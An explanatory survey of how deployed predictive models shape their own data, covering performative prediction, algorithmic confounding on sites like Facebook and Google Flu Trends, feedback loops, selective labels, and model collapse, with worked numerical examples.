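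- "Performative drift" comes from research on continuous streams of data. Gower-Winter and colleagues define it as the part of concept drift, a change in the data over time, that a model's predictions cause. They call the rest intrinsic drift.
- "Auto-induced distribution shift" is a change that a learning system causes in the inputs it later receives. The term draws attention to the system's own future data, and it applies to systems that choose actions as well as those that make predictions.

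A stable environment can be highly performative, because data can depend on predictions without drifting. Once the lender's prediction reaches 0.20, its data stop changing, so a monitoring tool would detect no further drift. But the lender's predictions still cause half of all defaults, since only 10% of borrowers would default at a prediction of 0.

### How much the framework covers

Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks and algorithmic recourse as instances of performative prediction. In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to an input, such as an image, so that a particular model misclassifies it. Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Both fit the definition because the altered data depend on the model.

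The definition is so broad that we learn little about a problem from knowing that it fits. It even includes ordinary supervised learning, as the case in which $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, as a case of performative prediction, and say that any performative prediction problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem. Knowing how strongly the data depend on the model is usually more informative, but there is little evidence about this. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would mean deploying many different models and waiting for people to respond to each, which could be slow, expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead add invented reactions to real data, although a few studies have examined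 real effects on outcomes.

Kehrenberg and colleagues themselves argue for a narrower definition, because the usual methods don't suit some of the cases the broader one covers. For example, an election forecast can change how people vote, but Kehrenberg and colleagues would rather pollsters kept their forecasts simple enough to audit than modeled how voters respond. A navigation app might avoid congestion by offering drivers several routes, without anyone calculating a stable model.

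The framework leaves out some of what other fields call performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner exclude MacKenzie's account of option pricing because in that case the practice of applying a theory, rather than a model's predictions as such, changed the market. This distinction isn't entirely clear for Black's price sheets, which were a model's output that traders acted on. It is clearer for the formula's effect on regulators. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also exclude Hacking's looping effects, in which psychiatrists change what counts as a disorder. A distribution map can describe more patients developing a disorder, but its list of possible features and outcomes is fixed.

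The definition is also ambiguous about which distribution has to change. Perdomo and colleagues say that a performative prediction changes the distribution of its target, but they also describe the distribution map $D(\theta)$ as covering the observed data. The two differ in cases of selective labels. If $D(\theta)$ describes the observed data, a lender that refuses applicants is making performative predictions, which is how Valdrighi and colleagues treat their example. If it describes the whole population, the refusals alone have no performative effect.

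## Algorithmic confounding: data shaped by the system that recorded it

Performative prediction describes how a model changes its data. Algorithmic confounding is the mistake of treating a pattern in such data as a fact about people when the recording system produced it.

In statistics, a confounder is something that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so distorts the apparent link between them. Suppose a video site has 2,000 viewers, half of them keen cooks, and its owners want to know whether putting a baking video on the home page makes people watch it. The site puts the video on the home pages of 900 of the cooks and 100 of the other viewers.

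| Viewers | Watched after seeing it on the home page | Watched without seeing it there |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cooks | 360 of 900 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 1,000 others | 10 of 100 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Everyone | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

The home page raises viewing by 20 percentage points for cooks and 5 for the others, an average of 12.5. The difference in the bottom row is 30.5 points because it also reflects the confounder, interest in cooking, which affects both who sees the video on the home page and who watches it.

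### A broad and a narrow definition

In the "Algorithmically confounded" section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik defines algorithmic confounding broadly, as all the ways in which the goals of a system's designers can put patterns into data. People who don't realise that a site is recording them won't react to it the way the law schools reacted to a magazine's rankings. Salganik warns that their behaviour still isn't natural, because companies design their sites to make people click on advertisements or post things. He compares such data to observations of people in a casino, which can teach a researcher something about human behaviour only if the researcher takes the setting into account.

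Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term more narrowly. They draw a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. One arrow runs directly from a viewer's preferences to what the viewer watches today. A longer path also starts from those preferences, which influenced what the viewer watched in the past. The site trained its recommender on those choices, the recommender picks what to display today, and the display influences what the viewer watches. Today's viewing then joins the training data. Confounding occurs when the site models viewing without accounting for its own recommendations, and so attributes the effects of both paths to preferences alone.

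In the baking example, 38% of cooks and 5.5% of the others watched the video, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If the site had treated the two groups alike, by putting the video on everyone's home page or on nobody's, the ratio would have been 4 to 1. A model that doesn't account for home page placement therefore overestimates the difference in taste, and a site that relied on that model might show the video to even fewer of the others.

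Strictly speaking, preferences are a confounder only when a researcher is estimating the effect of recommendations; if the aim is to measure what viewers like, the recommendations distort the measurement. Chaney and colleagues consider both problems and assume for simplicity that preferences stay fixed. If recommendations also change what people like, a researcher who wants to recover "true" preferences has to specify whether those are the preferences people had before or after the recommendations.

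The same error can affect comparisons between recommenders. Researchers often hide part of a log and test which system best predicts the hidden part. If an earlier recommender shaped the log, the test favours systems that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose public datasets are popular with researchers. It recommends films based on the choices of people with similar tastes, a method called collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filters probably have an advantage on its data.

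### Friendships on Facebook

*The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) mapped the friendships of all 721 million people who were active on Facebook in May 2011. Higher friend counts were almost always less common than lower ones, except for a small bump near 20. The bump arose because Facebook encouraged people with few friends to add more until they had 20. The researchers were affiliated with Facebook and knew this, but Salganik points out that outsiders could easily have invented stories about why 20 is a special number in human social life.

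The record was accurate, since people really had added those friends. It covered the whole active network, so a larger sample would not have helped. Facebook's fixed rule was enough to produce the bump without any prediction. The case therefore fits the broad definition of algorithmic confounding but isn't performative prediction.

Salganik also describes a "performative" kind of algorithmic confounding, harder to notice, in which designers build a social theory into a system and the system's data then seem to confirm the theory. By the 1980s, researchers had found that two people with a friend in common are more likely to be friends than two people chosen at random, a tendency called transitivity. Ugander and colleagues found it on Facebook too. For users with 100 friends, on average 14% of the pairs among those friends were friends with each other, about five times the figure from an earlier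 study of MSN Messenger. But Facebook's "People You May Know" feature tends to suggest friends of friends, so some of these friendships exist because of the feature.

*The Performativity of Networks* (Healy, 2015) compares this with option pricing, where traders who used the formula removed the discrepancies that economists would look for when testing it. In network theory, a person with two close friends who don't know each other is part of a "forbidden triad", which theorists expect to be rare. Facebook's suggestions encourage the two friends to connect. A "complacent analyst" who then tested the theory on Facebook's data would find it confirmed, and might trust the result more because the dataset was large. But some designers worry that a network of very similar people is dull, so they recommend something unexpected, which makes the network less like the one the theory predicts.

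Healy thinks the evidence that network theory has made itself truer is about as strong as the evidence that finance theory has, which is only circumstantial. One objection is that many of the methods came from computer science and statistics, not sociology. Healy replies that finance theory has mixed origins too. The objection matters for MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity, which requires that using the theory made the world more like it, but not for algorithmic confounding. If Facebook's engineers had suggested friends of friends only because they noticed that people often accept such suggestions, the data would contain just as many extra triangles, and an analyst would have to allow for them in the same way.

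Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, estimated the feature's effect using data from Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted separate trends to the days before and after the feature launched on 26 March 2008, and measured the gap between the two trends at the launch. People had been adding about 314 friendships a day, and the launch raised this by 201 to 356, depending on how the researchers fitted the trends. The average number of triangles each new friendship completed rose from about 6 to nearly 10. These estimates assume that the old trends would have continued without the feature, and the data covered only about half of the network's users.

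The extra friendships were not necessarily artificial. In an earlier analysis that Malik and Pfeffer describe, 60% of them were between people who could have connected on the site more than six months before. Some of these people may have been old friends who had not yet connected there, so the feature made Facebook a more complete record of their offline friendships. Others may have barely known each other, but people who accept a suggestion can start to interact, so a link the software prompted may become a real relationship.

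Malik and Pfeffer also studied a case in which probably only the record changed. Around 12 March 2004, average film ratings on Netflix jumped by about 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had joined earlier also began to give higher ratings, so new users can't explain the jump. One guess is that Netflix changed the words explaining each rating, for instance from "superb movie" to "loved it". Netflix did not respond to the researchers' request for information.

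### Google Flu Trends

Algorithmic confounding is only a possible explanation for the failure of Google Flu Trends, which used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In June 2011, Google reported that its search engine had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone who searched for "flu" might go on to search for treatments. In February 2012, it reported that people who searched for symptoms such as a cough would see possible diagnoses. The service's errors closely tracked searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold.

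If these changes were responsible, the distortion came from another part of the company changing how people searched, not from the flu estimates themselves. The flu model would then have counted the extra searches as extra illness.

Another problem was that Google's engineers had chosen their search terms from 50 million candidates by comparing them with only 1,152 data points, so some terms could easily have matched by chance. News coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu, though this is a poor explanation for two years of errors. Google never published the terms it used, and Salganik notes that outsiders can't inspect its search algorithm. They therefore can't work out how much each problem contributed.

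### Why a log is not enough

Ugander and colleagues knew what had caused the bump at 20 friends. Without such knowledge, a log often fits several explanations. Xie and colleagues give the example of a shop with steady sales. Demand may be steady and supplies sufficient, or the shop may have been about to run out when a forecast prompted an early delivery. If the shop sells 100 tins a week either way, the sales figures don't show which explanation is right. A manager who wrongly assumed the first might stop placing early orders and run out.

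Recording the predictions doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose each loan applicant has a debt score between 0 and 1, and both the lender's predicted default risk and the actual default rate always equal that score. Debt alone might cause the defaults, the predictions alone might cause them by raising interest rates, or both might contribute equally. If the lender predicted a risk of 0 for applicants with a score of 0.30, their default rate would be 30% on the first explanation, 0% on the second and 15% on the third. All three explanations fit the existing data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

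*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that this problem arises whenever predictions are a fixed function of people's features, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. In a simulation of such a case, a model that used the recorded predictions as an input did worse than one that ignored them. It attributed the whole relationship to the predictions, so it predicted badly when the researchers replaced the model that made them.

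### Random displays and inverse weighting

The most reliable way to separate the two effects is to make some decisions at random. If the video site tossed a coin to decide whether each viewer saw the baking video on the home page, the viewers who saw it there would on average be similar to those who didn't. About 25% of the first group and 12.5% of the second would watch it, which gives the correct effect. Malik and Pfeffer note that companies routinely run such experiments but that outside researchers have no access to the results.

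The probabilities needn't be equal, as long as the site records them. Suppose it had put the video on each cook's home page with a probability of 0.9 and on each other viewer's with a probability of 0.1. In inverse weighting, an analyst counts each viewer who watched as 1 divided by the probability of what happened to that viewer. A cook who saw the video on the home page and watched it counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 viewers. One of the others who did the same counts as 10, to make up for the nine in ten who didn't see it there. The estimated share of viewers who would watch if everyone saw the video on the home page is

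$$\frac{1}{2000}\left(\frac{360}{0.9} + \frac{10}{0.1}\right) = 0.25,$$

and the share who would watch if nobody did is

$$\frac{1}{2000}\left(\frac{20}{0.1} + \frac{45}{0.9}\right) = 0.125.$$

The difference is again 12.5 points. The analyst needs to know only the probability that the site used for each viewer, not which viewers like cooking.

Very small probabilities make the estimates unreliable. If the site had used a probability of 0.001 for the viewers who don't cook, perhaps only one would have seen the video on the home page. That person would represent all 1,000, so the estimate for the group would be either 0% or 100%, although the correct figure is 10%. With a probability of 0, there would be nothing to weight. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their simulations and got promising results. They advise companies to at least record what their recommenders were doing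 alongside what users did.

Inverse weighting estimates what people would do under a different display policy, which isn't quite the same as what they like. Viewers' interest in the baking video doesn't change with its position, yet 25% of them would watch it in one case and 12.5% in the other.

### Cutoffs and complex models

Regulations usually prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* describes two other situations in which recorded predictions can be enough.

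In the first, the predictions fall into categories. Suppose a lender labels applicants "high risk" and charges them more if they score at least 0.20. Applicants with scores of 0.199 and 0.201 are almost identical apart from the label. If 18% of those just below the cutoff default and 23% of those just above it do, the label probably caused the extra five percentage points. This assumes nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, which would be wrong if people could adjust the scores, as officials seem to have done with Colombia's poverty score. The comparison also doesn't show how the label affects someone with a score of 0.60, unless its effect is the same for everyone.

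In the second situation, the predictive model is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose a lender's prediction is the square of the debt score $x$, and the default rate is $0.5x + 0.5x^2$. If an analyst knows that the direct effect of debt on defaults is linear, the squared term must come from the predictions, so their effect is 0.5. But if the direct effect could also be curved, the analyst can't tell how much of the squared term comes from the predictions, and can't use the data to determine which assumption is right.

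The paper tested randomness, categories and complexity on American census data with simulated reactions. In each case, a model that took the predictions as an input anticipated outcomes under a new predictor about as well as a model trained on data from that predictor. Even a little randomness was enough. But the simulated reactions satisfied the assumptions by design. For instance, one person's prediction never affected another person's outcome, so the tests don't cover cases like the navigation app.

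### Adding noise to predictions

A company may suspect that a model is influencing its own inputs without knowing how. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are "newsy", partly from how often people click on them. If it features the newsy results, people click on them more, and the model then rates them as even newsier. An engineer who knew about this could stop featuring those results and see what changed. But in a large system where many models use one another's outputs, nobody may know all the ways a model's predictions can affect its later inputs.

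Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made if nobody had seen its earlier prediction. A strong correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions doesn't demonstrate this, because a page that really is newsy will score highly on both days. They therefore add a small random number $\nu_t$ to each prediction before the system uses it. If this number is related to the next prediction $\hat y_{t+1}$, the system must have feedback, because the number has nothing to do with the page itself. When the effect is linear, its strength is

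$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1}, \nu_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu_t)}.$$

Suppose an engineer randomly raises or lowers the score of each of 10,000 pages by 0.1, and the next day the raised pages score 0.06 higher on average than the lowered ones. The noise added to the two groups differed by 0.2, so the estimated feedback is $0.06/0.2 = 0.3$. If the next day's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of this estimate is $0.5/(0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}) = 0.05$, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Smaller noise disturbs users less but requires more pages for the same precision. Wager and colleagues show how to improve the precision by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's score that today's score predicts.

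They tested the method on a model from a working search engine, adding artificial feedback to its old logs. The method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, including a sudden jump, even though the artificial feedback didn't fit the method's assumptions. The test doesn't show whether the live system had any feedback. The method also misses effects that never reach the model's inputs, and it doesn't apply to Facebook's encouragement to reach 20 friends, which involved no prediction.

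Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiment, which swaps fixed predictions between groups, tests for a different effect. It compares the first and last cases in each period to see whether cases of a certain kind have become more common. Longer periods make an increase easier to detect because a reaction has more time to build up. People who return with very different features can hide the effect, since the experiment may count them in another group.

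Gower-Winter and colleagues also use "self-fulfilling" in an unusual sense. They call a loop self-fulfilling if making a certain prediction about a case leads to more cases like it, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a filter classes a spam message as genuine and the spammer sends more like it, the loop is self-fulfilling in their sense but not in the usual one, because the messages are still spam.

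### Keeping a record of the intervention

These methods require companies to keep information that they often discard. Xie and colleagues propose storing forecasts with the actions that followed, and they intend this for any series of measurements, not only medical ones. For each point in time, an organisation would store the earlier data, the version of the model, its forecast, the rule that turned the forecast into an action, the action, the circumstances (including any human decision to override the rule) and the outcome. A shop, for instance, would keep its estimated risk of running out of stock, its reordering rule and the order it placed, as well as its sales.

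The proposal is partly a response to AI agents that store the results of their actions and later use them as evidence. A shop's agent that stored only the steady sales might conclude that shortages never happen. Xie and colleagues propose that such agents label each stored observation as something that happened independently, a response to an intervention, or an unresolved mixture of the two.

If the shop always placed an early order when its forecast exceeded a fixed threshold, even this record would not show what early orders achieved, because it would contain no cases far above the threshold without one. If the shop sometimes decided at random, it would also need to store the probability of each decision, which inverse weighting requires. Keeping such a record is also difficult in practice because forecasting, decisions and record-keeping often take place in different software or organisations.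 Xie and colleagues leave open how small the record could be and still be useful.

### Exposure bias, selection bias and missing data

Exposure bias is one of several older terms that overlap with the narrow definition of algorithmic confounding. It arises because people can respond only to what they have encountered. Someone who hasn't watched a video may dislike it or may never have come across it, and a model that treats both as lack of interest will underrate videos that the site rarely shows.

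Selection bias is more general than algorithmic confounding. It occurs when the cases in a record differ systematically from the population an analyst wants to describe, and the system needn't be the cause. For example, people choose which films to watch and rate, so the average rating of a horror film comes mostly from people who like horror films. Chaney and colleagues point out that correcting for users' choices makes sense when the goal is to predict ratings. When the goal is to predict what people will choose to watch, those choices are the target, and the site should correct only for its own influence on them.

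Statisticians call data "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after they account for everything they have recorded. Ratings are missing not at random if people tend not to rate films they disliked. The gaps a recommender leaves can be easier to correct for. If it chooses what to display using only information in the site's log, an analyst with the full log can account for those choices, provided that every video had some chance of appearing. An outside researcher with only the viewing data may be unable to, because the displays depended on signs of people's tastes that the researcher can't see.

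None of these three terms can replace "algorithmic confounding" in its broad sense. Ugander and colleagues had data on every active Facebook user and every friendship between them, so neither missing data nor an unrepresentative sample caused the bump at 20 friends.

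## Feedback loops: what has to return to the model for a loop to exist

A system is a feedback loop, or closed-loop system, when its output changes the measurement that determines its next output. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, then turns it off when the temperature reading rises. Facebook's prompts encouraging users to reach 20 friends worked similarly, because they raised the friend counts that triggered them. Both are feedback loops, though neither involves a prediction or retraining.

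A heater on a timer is an open-loop system, because the room's temperature doesn't affect when the heater runs. Retraining alone doesn't close a loop. A weather service can refit its model every night to the latest measurements, but its forecasts don't change the weather. Pagan and colleagues would call this an open-loop system with memory, because the dataset grows but would have grown in the same way whatever the model had predicted.

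### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Feedback is reinforcing, or "positive", if it amplifies a change, and balancing, or "negative", if it counteracts one. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean that the result is good or bad. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative feedback loop" for a process in which prison makes credit harder to get, which leads to more crime. An engineer would call that positive feedback, because crime leads to more crime. Engineers usually prefer negative feedback because it keeps a system steady, as when a thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

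A loop is stable if it settles at a predictable value, and unstable if it oscillates or grows without limit. It is tempting to assume that reinforcing loops are unstable and balancing ones stable, but both assumptions can fail. Suppose that using a prediction $p_t$ and then retraining gives the next prediction,

$$p_{t+1} = a + b\,p_t.$$

The feedback is reinforcing if $b$ is positive and balancing if it is negative. The prediction stops changing if it reaches $a/(1-b)$, and each round multiplies its distance from that value by $b$.

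| $b$ | Feedback | Distance in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reinforcing | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Settles |
| 1.2 | Reinforcing | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | Runs away |
| −0.5 | Balancing | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Settles |
| −1.2 | Balancing | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Swings ever more widely |

The lender whose predictions settled at 0.20 fits the first row. When its influence was 1.2, its predictions climbed until every borrower defaulted, and stopped there because a default rate can't exceed 100%. A limit like this can stabilise a reinforcing loop, though not necessarily at a good value. The last row could describe an app that publishes yesterday's travel times to drivers who overreact to them, so the jam moves back and forth between two roads.

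Pagan and colleagues say that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems but not in nonlinear ones. The claim about linear systems is too strong, because the retraining process above is linear and settles when $b$ is 0.5. Stability depends on how much of a change comes back each time, which is also the idea behind the retraining theorem for performative prediction.

"Reinforcing" and "self-fulfilling" also differ in meaning. Voters who like to back a winner create reinforcing feedback, but the pollster's forecast of 48% moved the result away from that figure.

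### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of loop that make it hard to predict, before a model is released, how it will behave. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the video site's recommender does. The theoretically correct remedy is a bandit algorithm, which sometimes tries options that don't look best to learn about them. But these algorithms don't always scale to the number of options in real problems, so the paper suggests making some decisions at random or keeping some of the data free of the model's influence.

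In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. Suppose one system chooses which products to show on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. A change to the products alters which reviews people click on, the review system learns from those clicks, and the new reviews alter which products people click on. The systems can belong to different organisations. For example, two investment companies' models can affect each other through share prices, so a bug in one can change how the other trades. An engineer who examines only one of the systems won't find the loop, and infrequent updates make the loop harder to detect because its effects build up slowly.

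Sculley and colleagues offer these as warnings and don't measure how common such loops are. Their two categories also leave out some cases, such as a lender that causes defaults by raising interest rates. The lender has only one system, but that system changes the outcomes themselves, not just which outcomes enter the training data.

### Five ways for a decision to feed back

Pagan and colleagues cover that case. They reviewed 24 papers on feedback and fairness in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five kinds, according to which part of the process a decision alters.

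| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles change a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics that the model uses | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises | Measurement |
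| Model | Which cases join the training data | An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower default | Measurement |

Representation bias means the data don't match the population. Measurement bias means the recorded features or outcomes are a poor guide to what the analyst wants to know about some people. Historical bias can exist even when the data are accurate, because earlier unfair decisions have made people's circumstances unequal.

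Some of these loops are easy to confuse. A student who studies for an admissions test may become better prepared for college, which is an individual loop, or may only get a higher score, which is a feature loop. This is the distinction between improvement and gaming. Pagan and colleagues call either loop "adversarial" if people react strategically, and complain that many papers don't make clear which loop they mean. In lending, a sampling loop changes who applies for a loan, while a model loop changes whose repayments the lender sees.

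The table uses the word "affects" because a loop can also reduce a bias. Pagan and colleagues show this by simulating a website with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend, such as a video. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. The site can't observe this number directly, so it estimates it from how often the user clicked on similar recommendations. It recommends the item if the estimate is above 0.5, and retrains after every round.

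To create a sampling loop, they gave the first group an average interest of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Users who didn't get the recommendation left the site. A newcomer replaced each one, and the larger a group was, the more likely the newcomer was to belong to it. After 10,000 rounds, the second group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at about that size. The second group had started as a slight majority, so the loop created the imbalance instead of amplifying an existing one.

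The feature loop had the opposite effect. Both groups now had an average interest of 0.5, but the site's initial records contained random errors and understated the second group's interest by 0.2. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, and by round 50,000 the understatement had almost disappeared.

Both results depend on rules that the researchers chose. The second group would probably have shrunk less if newcomers had been equally likely to come from either group. The feature loop corrected the records only because the new information was accurate. In the simulated outcome loop, recommending the item made a click 20% more likely, and not recommending it made a click 20% less likely. The site's estimates of interest started out unbiased but ended up about 0.2 too high for the first group and about 0.2 too low for the second.

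### Selective labels and the group that nobody tests

In the simulated model loop, the site received data only from users it had recommended the item to. Its predictions soon became accurate for the first group but took much longer to do so for the second. Predictions for the second group improved only because a few of its members happened to have click records that led the site to recommend the item to them.

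Without such accidents, an error can last indefinitely. Suppose a lender estimates that 60% of a group would repay, when 80% actually would, and approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70%. It lends to nobody in the group, so it collects no repayments that could correct the estimate. The estimate can stay at 60% through years of retraining, and this doesn't require any change in the borrowers.

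If the lender instead believes that 80% of another group will repay when only 60% will, it lends to them, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. When a lender learns only from its own loans, the errors that remain therefore tend to be overly pessimistic.

A small experiment would help the first group. If the lender approved 100 of the group's applicants at random, about 80 would repay. The standard error would be 4 percentage points, so the result would probably be clearly above 70%. If 70% is the break-even repayment rate, the experiment would probably also make a profit. But the lender can't know this in advance, and if its original estimate had been right, the experiment would have lost money.

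*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*,$$

where $Y^*$ is the true outcome, $Z$ is 1 if an earlier decision selected the case and 0 if it didn't, and $Y$ is what the analyst sees. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, a refused applicant has the same $Y$ as a defaulter. The analyst therefore needs to know $Z$ as well, to avoid counting refusals as defaults.

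As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy based on those patients may be misleading.

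As with a recommender's choices, correcting for a lender's decisions is easier if they depended only on recorded information. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that decisions often also depend on unrecorded information. A loan officer may have approved applicants who made a good impression in an interview, and they may repay more often than others with identical files. The data are then missing not at random. The same can happen with bail, an example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A judge may detain a defendant because of something noticed in court that is not in the file, and nobody then finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

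Even complete records don't help if earlier decisions hid every outcome for a certain kind of case, because there are then no outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' consistent judgements to help fill these gaps. This could work well where the experts are right, but in the example above, loan officers who followed the lender's rule would have consistently refused a group in which 80% would have repaid.

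Selective labels also make new systems harder to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to use data collected under the decision system that one hopes to improve. The lender's old loans can't show whether a new model is right to approve the neglected group, because none of them went to that group.

Selective labels are a property of the data and do not by themselves create a feedback loop. If a court trains its first risk model on the outcomes of defendants whom judges released, the labels are selective, but the model's output has not yet affected its training data. The loop begins when the model influences whom judges release and the court then retrains it on those defendants' outcomes.

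### Models that label their own training data

The lender's data were missing some outcomes, whereas data collected from the web can contain a model's own guesses in place of the right answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which people let a model tag their photos and then post them online, where the developer later collects them to train the next version. Google researchers were worried enough about training their translation system on its own translations that they began watermarking its output.

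Taori and Hashimoto work out how far such a system can drift. In each round, people add $m$ correct labels and the model adds $k$ labels of its own. Suppose the model exaggerates some share, such as the proportion of women in medical photos whom it tags as nurses, by at most $\delta$ compared with its training data. If $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's total exaggeration, compared with correct labels, never exceeds

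$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

A simple case shows why. Let $b$ be the exaggeration in the training data once it has stopped changing. The model's labels then exaggerate by $b+\delta$ and make up $k/(m+k)$ of the new data, so

$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta),$$

which gives $b = k\delta/m$. The model adds another $\delta$ to this, which gives the limit above. If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and the model supplies half of the new labels, the limit is 4 points. If it supplies four-fifths of them, the limit is 10. If people stop adding labels, there is no limit.

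The size of $\delta$ depends partly on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will tag them all as nurses, which minimises its errors but makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time makes more errors but preserves the proportions.

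In one experiment, half the pictures in the original data showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which an image classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier had also become more accurate overall, because it had more data. Another experiment used photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds with the model again supplying 80% of the new labels, that share had risen to 97%. For activities with mostly men, the bias towards men grew.

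Taori and Hashimoto also used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. When the model drew words at random from the more likely options, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely passage as a whole, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data reduced the final figure to 0.8, but raised its perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the words, from 32 to 599.

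### Model collapse

If a model generates whole texts or images, its output can replace everything in the training data, not only the labels. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models degrades the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output may vary much less and bear little resemblance to the original data.

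Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 documents for its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the successor trains only on those documents, it can't learn about the disease from them. The models' own limitations add more errors.

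Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on a standard set of real texts, having it generate continuations, and training the next model on those. Performance worsened when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when each new model also trained on a random 10% of it. They used beam search, so some of the decline may have come from how they generated the text. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) also warn that generation settings that favour the most likely words remove rare cases from the next training set.

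The mathematical proof that collapse is inevitable assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. On the web, however, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if generated data accumulate alongside the real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero.

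The two papers use "collapse" differently. In the first, it means that errors grow without limit across generations. In the second, it means that a model trained on mixed data does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. Mixing could therefore keep errors bounded and still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, ask whether the errors eventually disappear. In their model, the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and generated points to all the earlier ones, and the next model trains on everything without knowing which points are real. If $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of batch $t$, and $w_t$ is the batch's share of all the data so far, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

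$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,w_t = \infty.$$

With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so any fixed share of real data is enough, however small. The real share can even shrink slowly towards zero, for instance like $1/\ln t$, but shrinking like $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too fast.

Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the average squared error of the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with real data, apart from a constant factor. If the generated fraction $\alpha$ is more than half, this error falls in proportion to $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of points. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about $10^{15}$ times as much if 99% is. Filtering out generated data therefore becomes much more valuable once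 it makes up most of each batch.

Turgeman and Tirer also repeatedly retrained an image generator on batches of pictures with varying proportions of real and generated ones. The generator improved on its first version if and only if the batches included some real pictures. But when most of the pictures were generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be responsible.

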